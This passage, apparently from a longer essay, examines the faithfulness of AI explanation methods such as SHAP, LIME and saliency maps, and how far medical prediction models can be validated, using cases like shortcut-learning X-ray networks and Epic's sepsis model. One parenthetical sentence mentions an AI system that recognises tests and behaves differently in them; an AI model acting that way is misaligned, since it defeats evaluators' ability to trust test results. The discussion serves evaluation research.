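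LIME fits its linear formula to slightly altered copies of this applicant's data, so its weights describe how small changes to that data would affect the model's output, while SHAP's scores compare her with everyone else.

The usual test of faithfulness is to delete the inputs with the highest attributions and measure how much the model's output or accuracy falls. This applicant's score drops by 40 without her payment record and by 30 without her income. The payment record also has the higher attribution, so the attribution passes. For images, researchers blank out the pixels with the highest attributions first. If the attribution is good, the model should fail sooner than it does when they blank out pixels at random.

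However, an image full of blank patches is unlike the images the model was trained on, and the model may fail for that reason alone. Some researchers therefore retrain the model on images without the deleted pixels, but then they are testing a different model from the one they wanted to explain. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that such tests measure different aspects of faithfulness, and that a method can pass one and fail another.

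### An input that carries no information about the outcome

An attribution can pass the deletion test and still mislead people badly. The simplest example in Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, has two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and an outcome $Y$. $X_2$ is independent of $Y$, so knowing it doesn't help anyone guess $Y$. The other input is

$$X_1 = Y - X_2$$

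and all three quantities average zero. $X_1$ might be a sensor reading that mixes the signal with background noise, and $X_2$ a separate measurement of the noise. The model $X_1 + X_2$ cancels the noise and predicts $Y$ perfectly.

If $Y = 1$ and $X_2 = 3$, then $X_1 = -2$. With neither input revealed, the model's average output is 0. Revealing $X_1$ lowers the output by 2 and revealing $X_2$ raises it by 3, in either order. SHAP therefore credits $X_2$ with +3, although $X_2$ carries no information about $Y$. LIME has the same problem, since it gives both inputs a weight of 1.

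$X_2$ is a suppressor variable, like weight in the formula for a child's age. It improves predictions by correcting another input. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a good model corrects for age, and an attribution method then lists age as important. A doctor could easily conclude, wrongly, that older people are more likely to have the disease.

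The deletion test doesn't expose the problem. Without $X_2$, the model outputs −2 when the right answer is 1, so the test confirms that $X_2$ is important. Wilming and colleagues derive the same result for a noisier version of the example, and show that several other popular methods also assign importance to the suppressor. Haufe and colleagues conclude that neither explanation methods nor the tests of their faithfulness properly account for how the inputs relate to one another in the data.

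One reply is that the +3 correctly describes the function and is wrong only if read as a claim about the world. The formula does add 3, just as the rule about asthma correctly described what the rule-based model computed. Afroogh and colleagues, who include Haufe, accept that these methods by default explain the model rather than the world, but object that developers offer the methods to doctors and other professionals, who want to know about the world.

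The reply seems correct, but it leaves open which claim about the function people need. Suppose $X_2$ rises from 3 to 4. If someone only edits the number on the form, the output rises from 1 to 2. If the real quantity changes, $X_1$ falls to −3 at the same time and the output stays at 1. Anna, who suspects a false entry in her record, needs to know the effect of editing the form. A doctor considering a treatment to change $X_2$ needs to know the effect of changing the real quantity, and SHAP's +3 would mislead her.

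Confusing the two could do harm. Imagine that $X_2$ records a loan applicant's sex and $X_1$ is a test score biased against one sex. The model uses sex to remove the bias, so its output is unrelated to sex. If a regulator saw a large attribution for sex and ordered the lender to remove sex from the model, the model would rely on the biased score alone.

Some methods do give $X_2$ a score of zero. One of them, Pattern, scores an input by how closely it varies with the model's output across the data. This would suit the doctor but mislead a developer looking for inputs to drop, because the model stops working without $X_2$. Haufe and colleagues accept that no single explanation can serve every purpose.

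They also extend the criticism to interpretable models. Few models are easier to read than $X_1 + X_2$, yet a reader who didn't know how the data arose would probably misunderstand it. Rudin's models remove the risk that an explanation misdescribes the calculation, but readers can still misunderstand the model in this way.

It can be hard to tell whether the explanation or the model is at fault. Afroogh and colleagues describe a network that read requests for brain scans and chose the scanning protocol. Deleting the words that an attribution method highlighted sharply reduced the network's accuracy, so the attributions passed the deletion test. Experts then found that many of these words were generic, while words that should have determined the protocol were not highlighted. The network might have relied on the wrong words, the attribution might have misdescribed the network, or the deletion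 test might have detected only some of the words that mattered. The deletion result is at least some evidence that the network did use the generic words. If it did, the experts had found a fault in the model, which is what the pneumonia team wanted explanations to reveal.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

An explanation of what a network has learned should change if the network loses what it learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used this idea to build two tests of *saliency maps*, which are feature attributions that mark the important pixels of an image. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might have the label 7, and trained a network until it had memorised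 over 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network is no more accurate than chance on new images.

GradCAM passed, and so did plain gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps however many layers the researchers had randomised. These maps looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and needs no training. The outline of a bird is in the photograph whatever the network does, so a map that traces it can look like a good explanation of why the network recognised a bird even when it isn't one. With another method, Integrated Gradients, people could still make out the bird after several layers had been randomised, although the positive and negative scores no longer matched the original ones.

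Rudin gives an example, repeated by Afroogh and colleagues, in which a method produced almost identical explanations for why a photograph of a dog might show a husky and why it might show a flute.

The results of these checks depend on the images, though. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated them with pictures that contained more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided BackProp now highlighted the right object, and its maps for the trained network looked different from its maps for a random one, so it passed, as did plain gradients. It may have failed before partly because a picture with a single object offers little else to highlight. The checks can rule a method out for a particular use, but passing them doesn't prove that its maps are correct, since a method that turned the network's weights into meaningless speckles would also produce a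 new map whenever the weights changed.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports similar failures in methods that look inside a network. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

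The 2025 paper's equivalent of the salmon is BERT, a well-known language network, with random weights in place of trained ones. When it was given 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its activity correlated with whether the review was positive. About five in every hundred such correlations will look significant by luck, and a standard correction removes them. But a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the network's activity, also predicted the sentiment to some extent. A random network still turns different words into different numbers, so a probe can learn which numbers go with unfavourable words even though the network itself has learned nothing about film reviews.

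The paper recommends also running every method on a random network and counting only what exceeds the result from that network. For probes, this eliminated some false discoveries and made others look much smaller. The comparison takes little compute. Neuroscientists can't do the same, because they can't build a second brain with the same anatomy and random connections.

### When methods disagree

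Different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which some explanations contradicted each other, and the people they surveyed had used 16 techniques for feature attribution alone. Even versions of SHAP disagree, because the usual one fills in missing inputs without regard to the revealed ones, while another uses values that tend to accompany the revealed ones.

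The difference can be large. In the earlier case, $X_1 = -2$ and $X_2 = 3$. If $Y$ and $X_2$ follow normal distributions with the same spread, someone who knows only that $X_1$ is −2 should expect $Y$ to be −1, and someone who knows only that $X_2$ is 3 should expect 0. If $X_1$ comes first, it contributes −1 and $X_2$ contributes +2. If $X_2$ comes first, it contributes nothing and $X_1$ contributes +1. Averaged over the two orders, $X_1$ contributes 0 and $X_2$ contributes +1, whereas the usual version gave −2 and +3. Both pairs add up to the model's output of 1, and each is correct by its own definition.

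Disagreement between explanation methods makes it easier to mislead people. Haufe and colleagues note that a company that has to justify a decision could try several methods and send out whichever explanation it liked best. Someone promoting a new method can likewise choose the measure of faithfulness that favors it most, because different measures rank methods differently.

People often prefer SHAP because it provably has attractive properties, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that these guarantee less than they seem to. The properties are *completeness*, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output, and *linearity*, which means that an input that doesn't interact with the others gets the same score as it would alone. Integrated Gradients also has both.

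The trouble is easiest to see in a model with a single input. Suppose the lender looks only at income, Anna's income gives her 160 points, and the average applicant gets 100. Completeness requires that her income get a score of +60. It gets that score whether the model's curve is rising or falling at her income, so she can't tell from the score whether earning more would help. If she had the average 100 points, her income would get a score of 0, even where a small rise in income would change the result a lot.

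Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen with many inputs, provided that the class of models is rich enough, as neural networks are. Any behaviour near Anna's case is compatible with any score for a given input, because a model can behave differently for applicants far from her and so shift the average. If she tries to tell a rising curve from a falling one by the attribution alone, then

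$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

in the worst case. A rule that catches 90% of falling curves would also mistake at least 90% of rising ones for falling, which is no better than guessing.

The theorem is about the worst case, so attributions might be more reliable for the networks that people actually train. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They raised and lowered individual inputs and compared each network's responses with the attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were almost always about as accurate as guessing. Plain gradients and LIME, which describe only how a network behaves near a given case, did much better on some of the tables but not on the images. These results matter in medicine, where one group had taken Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain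 entry criteria for cancer trials made no difference to the estimated effect on survival.

This impossibility result is still good evidence that people can measure the quality of explanations. Bilodeau and colleagues could grade SHAP because they had chosen a definite question and could find the true answer by running the model. Running the model is also a crude explanation method. In their example, someone wants to know whether a model responds to small changes in ten pixels that contain a watermark. If the model's output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs will detect a response over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs varied together, so this method wouldn't work for every pixel of a photograph.

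### Whether a simple explanation can be faithful

Two arguments are meant to show that an explanation simple enough to understand must be wrong. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, offers a mathematical one. He measures the complexity of a function by the length of the shortest computer program that computes it, written $K$. His complexity-gap theorem covers any model $f$ and any explanation $g$ that is simpler by more than a constant $c$:

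$$K(g) < K(f) - c \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \neq g(x) \text{ for at least one input } x$$

The proof is brief. If $g$ and $f$ agreed on every input, the short program for $g$ would also compute $f$, so $f$ could not be more complex than $g$.

The theorem is true, but it doesn't rule out much. It allows an explanation that is wrong for only one applicant in a million. The measure $K$ also has little to do with how many parameters a model has. A network with 50 million parameters that had learned to compute $X_1 + X_2$ would have a tiny $K$, and a two-term formula would explain it perfectly.

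Rao adds that accurate explanations get very long as the number of inputs grows. A grid that lists one output per cell can describe any model whose output changes smoothly. Halving the error requires halving the width of the cells, which multiplies the number of cells by 4 if there are two inputs and by 1,024 if there are ten. But a grid is just one kind of explanation that works for any smooth model, and many models have a much shorter one. For example, a scoring table with ten rows can be described with only ten numbers.

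Rao also concludes that no regulation can require unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error in those explanations all at once. That would be a problem for a law that required a readable copy of the whole model. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU's Court of Justice asked only for an intelligible account of how the agency had used one customer's data. Rao shows that an explanation of a limited region, such as a straight line fitted around a single law school applicant, can be much simpler than an explanation of the whole model.

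Afroogh and colleagues' proxy model paradox starts from their point that a perfect substitute would leave no black box to explain. If the substitute is incomplete, they argue, nobody understands how it relates to the black box, so a third model has to explain the relation. Either that model is complete, which makes the other two unnecessary, or it needs a fourth, and so on without end.

The regress depends on the assumption that someone has to explain how the substitute relates to the black box. Usually it is enough to measure how often the two disagree. Suppose a bank runs both models on 1,000 new applicants and they disagree about 40. The substitute is wrong about the black box's output for about 4% of applicants like these, give or take a percentage point or so, and the bank doesn't need a third model to find this out. The other half of the dilemma, a complete substitute, isn't a problem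 either, because the bank could discard the black box and use the substitute, as Rudin would want.

Cheng (2026) goes further in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, arguing that readable rules cannot capture everything a language model does. If they could, Cheng reasons, they would amount to an expert system, the kind of program that people wrote by hand in the 1980s, and those programs were far weaker than language models. But this shows only that people failed to write good enough rules, not that none exist. Cheng also grants that partial explanations are valuable for science and safety.

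Neither Rao's theorem nor the paradox applies to a partial explanation with a known error, because it isn't meant to match the model everywhere. Rudin's objections still partly apply, since a defendant can't tell whether the explanation is wrong in his case, and it may be based on the wrong inputs even where its output matches the model's.

An explanation's error must therefore be measured on the claim that someone wants to rely on. For example, "Changing the asthma entry from yes to no would raise this patient's predicted risk from 9% to 12%" leaves out nearly everything about the model, but running the model twice would show whether the claim is exactly right.

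### Unmeasurable or badly specified

Haufe and colleagues blame the field's problems on bad specification. Researchers typically invent an algorithm and then look for uses for it, so the algorithm ends up defining what counts as important. Haufe and colleagues would first ask the people who need an explanation what they want to know, and turn the answer into a formal problem. They would then design a method, prove what they could about it, and test it on artificial data with the right answer built in. They would consider qualities such as robustness last.

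This diagnosis fits the evidence better than the claim that the quality of an explanation can't be measured, because Guided BackProp and SHAP failed tests they could have passed. But no test can measure an explanation's quality in general, before anyone has said what the explanation is for. Haufe and colleagues admit that even then, nobody can formally prove that a formal problem captures what people wanted to know. Predictions have partly the same problem, since they also have many competing measures and nobody can prove that AUC is the one a hospital should care about.

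How hard an explanation is to check depends on what it is about. Claims about what the model would output if an input changed are often easier to check than predictions, because nobody has to wait for the outcome. Claims about the world are harder to check. In the suppressor example, the formula alone doesn't show that $X_2$ has no connection with $Y$. Finding that out requires the data, and finding out what a treatment would do usually requires an experiment as well.

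Claims about mechanisms inside a network may be the hardest to evaluate. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, networks often contain several pathways that could each produce the same behaviour. If a researcher disables one, another may take over, and several incompatible accounts can fit the observations equally well. More observations of the same kind wouldn't show which account is right, though more targeted interventions might. This is the best argument that the quality of some explanations can't be measured even in principle, because there may be no single correct account. Even then, researchers can measure how well each account predicts the effects of interventions on the network.

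The critics have a stronger case against explainability research as it stands. Moshkovitz and colleagues doubt that trial and error will eventually produce good foundations, as it did to some extent in deep learning. They doubt it because deep learning researchers could see their test scores improve long before they had a theory, and explainability has no comparable signal. It could get one for particular tasks if researchers made claims that could turn out false. For example, if a bank tells Anna that a missed payment lowered her score by 20 points, anyone with access to the model can check the claim, but calling the payment "an important factor" is too vague to test.

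## How far predictive accuracy can be verified

Anyone can check a prediction once its outcome is known, as critics of explainability point out. But a hospital that buys a model wants to know how well it will predict for future patients. The hospital has to infer that from a test, and some tests support the inference much better than others.

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, holds that a claim has passed a *severe test* only if, were the claim false, the test would probably have shown it. In *The AI/ML Wars*, a 2022 post on her blog Error Statistics, she considers whether a patient should prefer a machine that succeeds in 90% of operations to a surgeon who succeeds in 80%. The answer depends on where the numbers come from, since the hardest cases may go to the surgeon. Mayo takes no side between explanations and black boxes. She wants clinical trials where they are feasible, and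 suggests that people need "probative AI", meaning tools for probing any model for faults. She applies the same standard to explanations. If a method had no chance of detecting bias, its failure to find any is not evidence that the model is fair.

Tests of predictive accuracy form a rough ladder. Higher steps generally cost more and can expose faults that lower ones miss:

| Step | What the testers do | What they can learn | What they can miss |
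|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | Score the model on cases kept back from training | Whether it has just memorised its training cases | Quirks that the test cases share with the training cases |
| External validation | Score it on records from another place or period | Whether its accuracy survives that change | Quirks common to both sets of records, and problems at the next hospital |
| Prospective study | Run it on new patients and wait for the outcomes | Whether it works with the data that doctors have at the time | Whether correct predictions help anyone |
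| Randomised trial | Choose at random who gets the model, and compare outcomes | Whether using it makes people better off | Effects of later versions, other settings and rare failures |
| Monitoring in use | Keep comparing predictions with outcomes | Whether performance is changing | Why it is changing, since the model may itself have altered treatment |

London's scheme for medical models covers nearly all of this. Most published models have much less evidence behind them.

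### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model with 90% accuracy is really better than one with 89%, and tests each on a separate set of patients. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies, the number of patients needed for each model is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, \big[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 keeps the risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With these accuracies,

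$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0900 + 0.0979)}{0.0001} \approx 14{,}700$$

Testing both models on the same patients takes fewer patients than testing them on separate groups, because only the patients on whom one model is right and the other wrong can show which is more accurate. If the models differ in this way on 5% of patients, about 3,900 patients in total are enough.

Rare failures are harder to rule out. If a model fails with probability $p$ in each case, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the developer needs enough cases that a model with exactly that rate would have got through them all at most 5% of the time:

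$$(1 - 0.0001)^n \leq 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999} \approx 30{,}000$$

A single failure during testing raises the number of cases needed to about 47,000. A study the size of the ADNEX validation, with 894 women, could at best show that the failure rate is below about 1 in 300.

These numbers are large but not prohibitive. The real difficulty is that both calculations treat the test cases as a random sample of the cases the model will meet in use. Mayo cites the econometrician Aris Spanos, who complains that algorithmic modellers assume something like this without testing it. If the assumption is false, collecting another 30,000 cases from the same hospital doesn't help. (It also fails for an AI system that recognises tests and behaves differently in them.)

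### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

This assumption failed for a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) reports that the network reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two systems, but only 0.815 at a third. A rule that did not use the X-rays, and ranked patients only by how common pneumonia was in their hospital system, scored 0.861 on the held-out set. A network could therefore achieve most of its score by identifying where an X-ray came from, and testing it on more held-out X-rays from those two systems would not have revealed the problem.

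The early models for detecting COVID-19 had an even worse version of this problem. Their developers typically took positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the sources matched the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built networks the same way, using 408 positive X-rays that other researchers had collected from websites and figures in scientific papers, and more than 112,000 negative ones from a single American hospital. The networks did very well on held-out images but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

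DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the cause. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the picture and the small markers radiographers use to label the patient's left or right side. To check whether the markers mattered, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray rose by a factor of about a million, a larger increase than from almost any of 1,000 swaps of random patches. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image also raised the odds, because patients in the positive X-rays tended to be positioned that way.

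The external test therefore showed that something was wrong, the saliency maps suggested what it was, and an experiment confirmed it. According to the Allen School (2021), the computer science school where the three researchers worked, they had suspected the models from the start because of how the developers had assembled the data. Anyone who read a description of the dataset could have suspected the same without running the models.

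Simpler models didn't solve the problem. A smaller network lost as much accuracy in Spain, and so did a logistic regression that used features extracted by another network. The researchers also trained networks on the Spanish X-rays, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative images came from one region. These networks also did badly on the first dataset.

DeGrave and colleagues also argue that external validation can miss shortcuts that work in more than one place. Networks can recognise a patient's sex from a chest X-ray almost as easily at new hospitals as at the old one, so if more men than women have the disease at both, a network can do fairly well at both by recognising men. They conclude that developers should have to use explainable AI before a model reaches the clinic, but this seems stronger than their evidence supports. Testing the model separately on men and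 women would expose this shortcut, while a saliency map that highlights the chest might not, since the model could be using the chest to detect either disease or sex. But someone has to think of sex as a possible shortcut before testing men and women separately, and an explanation might suggest it.

People can also look for shortcuts in the data before there is a model to explain. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks, called "detectives", that each detect one irrelevant property of an image, such as its sharpness. If a detective can separate a dataset's positive X-rays from its negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, and none in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. It can't find shortcuts that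 the designers of the detectives didn't think of.

Not every medical model fails this way. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviewed six studies from 2022 to 2025, and most of the drops in performance were small. One prostate cancer detector's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.91 on external scans, and a chest scan classifier's fell from 0.91 to 0.90. However, six studies is a small sample, and developers may be less likely to publish a model that fails.

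A good external result may also not hold over time. *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* reports that one model's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a larger and more recent set of X-rays. The newer patients differed in immunisation and disease severity, among other things, and the researchers could not be certain which change caused the drop.

### Models that pass the same test and differ in use

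Held-out scores have another weakness, even when the dataset has no obvious shortcut. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained the same kind of network repeatedly, changing only the random seed that sets details such as the starting weights. The networks scored almost identically on held-out data, but their scores differed much more on stress tests, such as pixelated photographs or retinal images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

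D'Amour and colleagues call this *underspecification* because the training data and the held-out test don't determine which of many equally good models a developer ends up with. These models all belong to the same Rashomon set. Rudin sees a large set as an opportunity, but it is a risk for a hospital because which model it bought is partly a matter of luck, and two models with the same score may behave quite differently when the hospital buys a new scanner.

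The researchers found this out by running more tests, without needing explanations, but they had to know which changes to try. A hospital can ask for a stress test only for a change that someone has foreseen, such as a planned replacement of its scanners.

### Accurate about the wrong outcome

People often disagree about what a model should predict. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs start to fail, and hospitals try to catch it early. Epic, an American medical-records software company, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model that warns of it. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but when University of Michigan researchers tested the model on their hospital's patients in 2021, they found an AUC of 0.63.

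The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute reports that 2,552 of 38,455 hospital stays involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of these (67%), even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of the alerts were right, so doctors had to examine eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Both AUC figures were calculated correctly. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic counted the patients whom hospitals billed for sepsis, and dated the onset to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition closer to that of the American health authorities, and ignored warnings that came after a doctor had acted. Epic's model was fairly good at predicting which cases doctors would notice, which is of little use to a doctor looking for cases she has missed.

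The model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so this input reveals part of the answer. This problem is called *data leakage*, where the inputs contain information about the outcome that a user would not have, or could not use, when she needs the prediction. In 2023, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found reports of leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. They re-examined studies in which complex models had appeared to predict civil wars far better than logistic regression. The advantage disappeared once they corrected the leaks. They found the errors by checking how researchers had prepared their data, which they could not have learned from a higher test score or a saliency map.

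Epic's first model was a form of logistic regression. Like COMPAS, it was opaque largely because its owner kept it secret. A doctor with a list of its inputs could have asked about the antibiotics straight away, but she would still have needed the Michigan test to find out how badly the model performed.

The second version of Epic's sepsis model uses boosted trees tuned to each hospital's records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed it through 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. Epic also changed the inputs and the definition of sepsis, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the type of model, and the result is not clear evidence for black boxes.

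Even this good result left a lot for each hospital to check:

- A score of 14 was enough to catch 60% of sepsis cases in Michigan, while at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta the equivalent score was 37. A threshold copied from Atlanta would have missed many more patients in Michigan.
- Only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged at these thresholds turned out to have sepsis.
- The study left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable then. At Michigan, these were 30% of all sepsis cases.

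A model is also harder to test when doctors are already using it. The study counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if someone had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, and the patient might then count as a sepsis case that the model had predicted correctly. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small. They did not test whether the alerts saved lives. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

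A model can do harm by predicting the wrong outcome, even if it predicts that outcome accurately. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's costs for the following year as a stand-in for how much help the patient needed. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that led to automatic referral, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The researchers estimated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients getting extra help from 18% to 47%.

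No test of the cost predictions, however large, could have revealed this. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by comparing the scores with a different outcome, patients' actual health. Explaining individual scores would probably not have helped much, because past costs and diagnoses are sensible inputs for predicting future costs. The most useful fact about the algorithm was that its developers had trained it to predict costs.

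### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

All these tests assume that the outcome doesn't depend on the prediction, but in medicine it often does, because doctors change treatment in response to the prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can then harm patients while its AUC stays the same or even rises.

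In their example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, it decides to reserve it for patients who are likely to live longer. Its model predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and correctly gives patients with fast-growing tumours a lower chance of living longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it helps most.

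Some invented numbers show what happens to the AUC. Suppose half of the patients have slow-growing tumours and gain nothing from the treatment, and these are the shares who survive six months:

| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model (everyone treated) | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| After the model (only slow-growing treated) | 60% | 20% | 0.71 |

Of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more now die within six months. The gap between the two groups' death rates has widened, so the model ranks patients better than before, and a hospital that monitors only the AUC would conclude that the model is working well.

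Effective treatment can also make a useful model look less accurate. If a model identifies people at high risk of a heart attack and doctors give them effective drugs, fewer of them have heart attacks and the model's AUC may fall. A hospital that took this as a sign of failure might withdraw a model that was saving lives.

A calibration check would reveal the problem in the radiotherapy case, since the model still predicts 40% survival for a group in which only 20% survive. But the check can't show by itself whether the model caused harm or benefit, because successful treatment also makes the old predictions wrong. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, either it has changed nobody's treatment or it has changed treatment only where treatment makes no difference. The proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no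 input and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or nobody. The problem probably occurs in other settings too, although it is harder to say how often.

A self-fulfilling prediction can also prevent anyone from collecting the evidence that would disprove it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that refuses ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. If ECMO later improves enough to save stem-cell transplant recipients in this group, nobody at the hospital will find out, because none of them receives it.

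With a readable model, the cancer doctors could see that it relies on tumour growth. They might well approve, because the link with survival is real and, unlike the asthma pattern, looks sensible. To foresee the harm, they would also have to know how the tumours respond to radiotherapy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues instead recommend a *cluster randomised trial*, which gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other patients. This would reveal the harm even if nobody understood its cause.

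### A trial of AI in breast screening

In a large randomised trial called MASAI, Swedish researchers tested an AI system for reading mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen for breast cancer. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial, the AI gave each one a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. Lund University explains that the AI also marked suspicious areas for them.

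*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening misses and that are found before the next round or within two years. This is a better test than the number of cancers that screening finds, because a system could increase that number by detecting tumours that would never have caused harm.

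| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval: 35% lower to 18% higher). The researchers had planned to conclude that AI was no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, and they did. The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, radiologists in the AI group also had 44% less reading to do, and screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, compared with 5.0 without it.

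The trial was too small to settle whether AI reduces interval cancers. By the formula for comparing two models, it would have needed about 590,000 women in each group, roughly eleven times as many as it had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000. Only a few health systems could run such a large trial, and the software would probably be obsolete by the time the trial ended.

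MASAI is still very good evidence for using this AI in a programme like Sweden's, and the comparison did not require anyone to explain how the AI calculated its scores. Even if the AI relied on a shortcut, the trial measured how women fared with that shortcut in place. Another country, with different machines and patients, would have more reason to worry about a shortcut. Radiologists in the trial could also look at each area the AI marked and decide for themselves whether it was cancer. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence for using an opaque system whose suggestions experts can check than for using one whose output they would have to take on trust.

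### Whether explanations find faults nobody suspects

In the X-ray, sepsis and health-cost cases, the first firm evidence of a fault came from a test. Explanations were most useful in the X-ray case, where they helped find the cause. But DeGrave and colleagues already suspected a shortcut when they looked at their saliency maps, and a strange side marker is easy to see. An auditor usually doesn't know whether a model has a fault or what the fault is.

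In 2022, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested this situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added an artefact (a tag, a pattern of stripes or a slight blur) to medical X-rays and dog photographs that had a particular label. They then trained networks on these images and confirmed that the networks relied on the artefacts. Because they knew the cause of the fault, they could grade three kinds of explanation: feature attributions, methods that measure the influence of a human concept, and methods that identify the training images that most affected a prediction.

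The explanation methods tested were ineffective when the user didn't know which artefact to look for, especially for blur, which has no single location for a map to highlight. Feature attributions also produced false alarms, pointing to artefacts that the networks did not use. These results are fairly strong evidence that a hospital could not run an explanation tool on a model and expect it to find whatever is wrong. Explanations may still help someone who already suspects a particular problem, and the results don't apply to Rudin's interpretable models, because only post-hoc methods were tested.

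Researchers had reported that neural networks could tell from ordinary microscope slides which genetic mutation was driving a tumour. Pathologists can't do this by eye, so they could not judge whether the networks were using the right features. Carney Institute's *Explainable AI busts open black boxes* describes how another group, at Brown University, used a laser to cut small clusters of cells out of lung tumours and tested each cluster for a mutation in the KRAS gene. The group trained a network on clusters whose mutation status they knew, then ran it on a slide containing many clusters and compared its predictions with the laboratory results.

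The network usually classified ordinary slides correctly but was often wrong about individual clusters. On ordinary slides it had been relying on signs of inflammation, which is only weakly associated with the mutation and has many other causes. The Carney Institute, where the group works, presents this as a success for explainability, but the decisive step was a more detailed test, in which the researchers knew the right answer for each cluster instead of only for the whole slide. By explaining the error afterwards, the researchers learned why the earlier studies had gone wrong.

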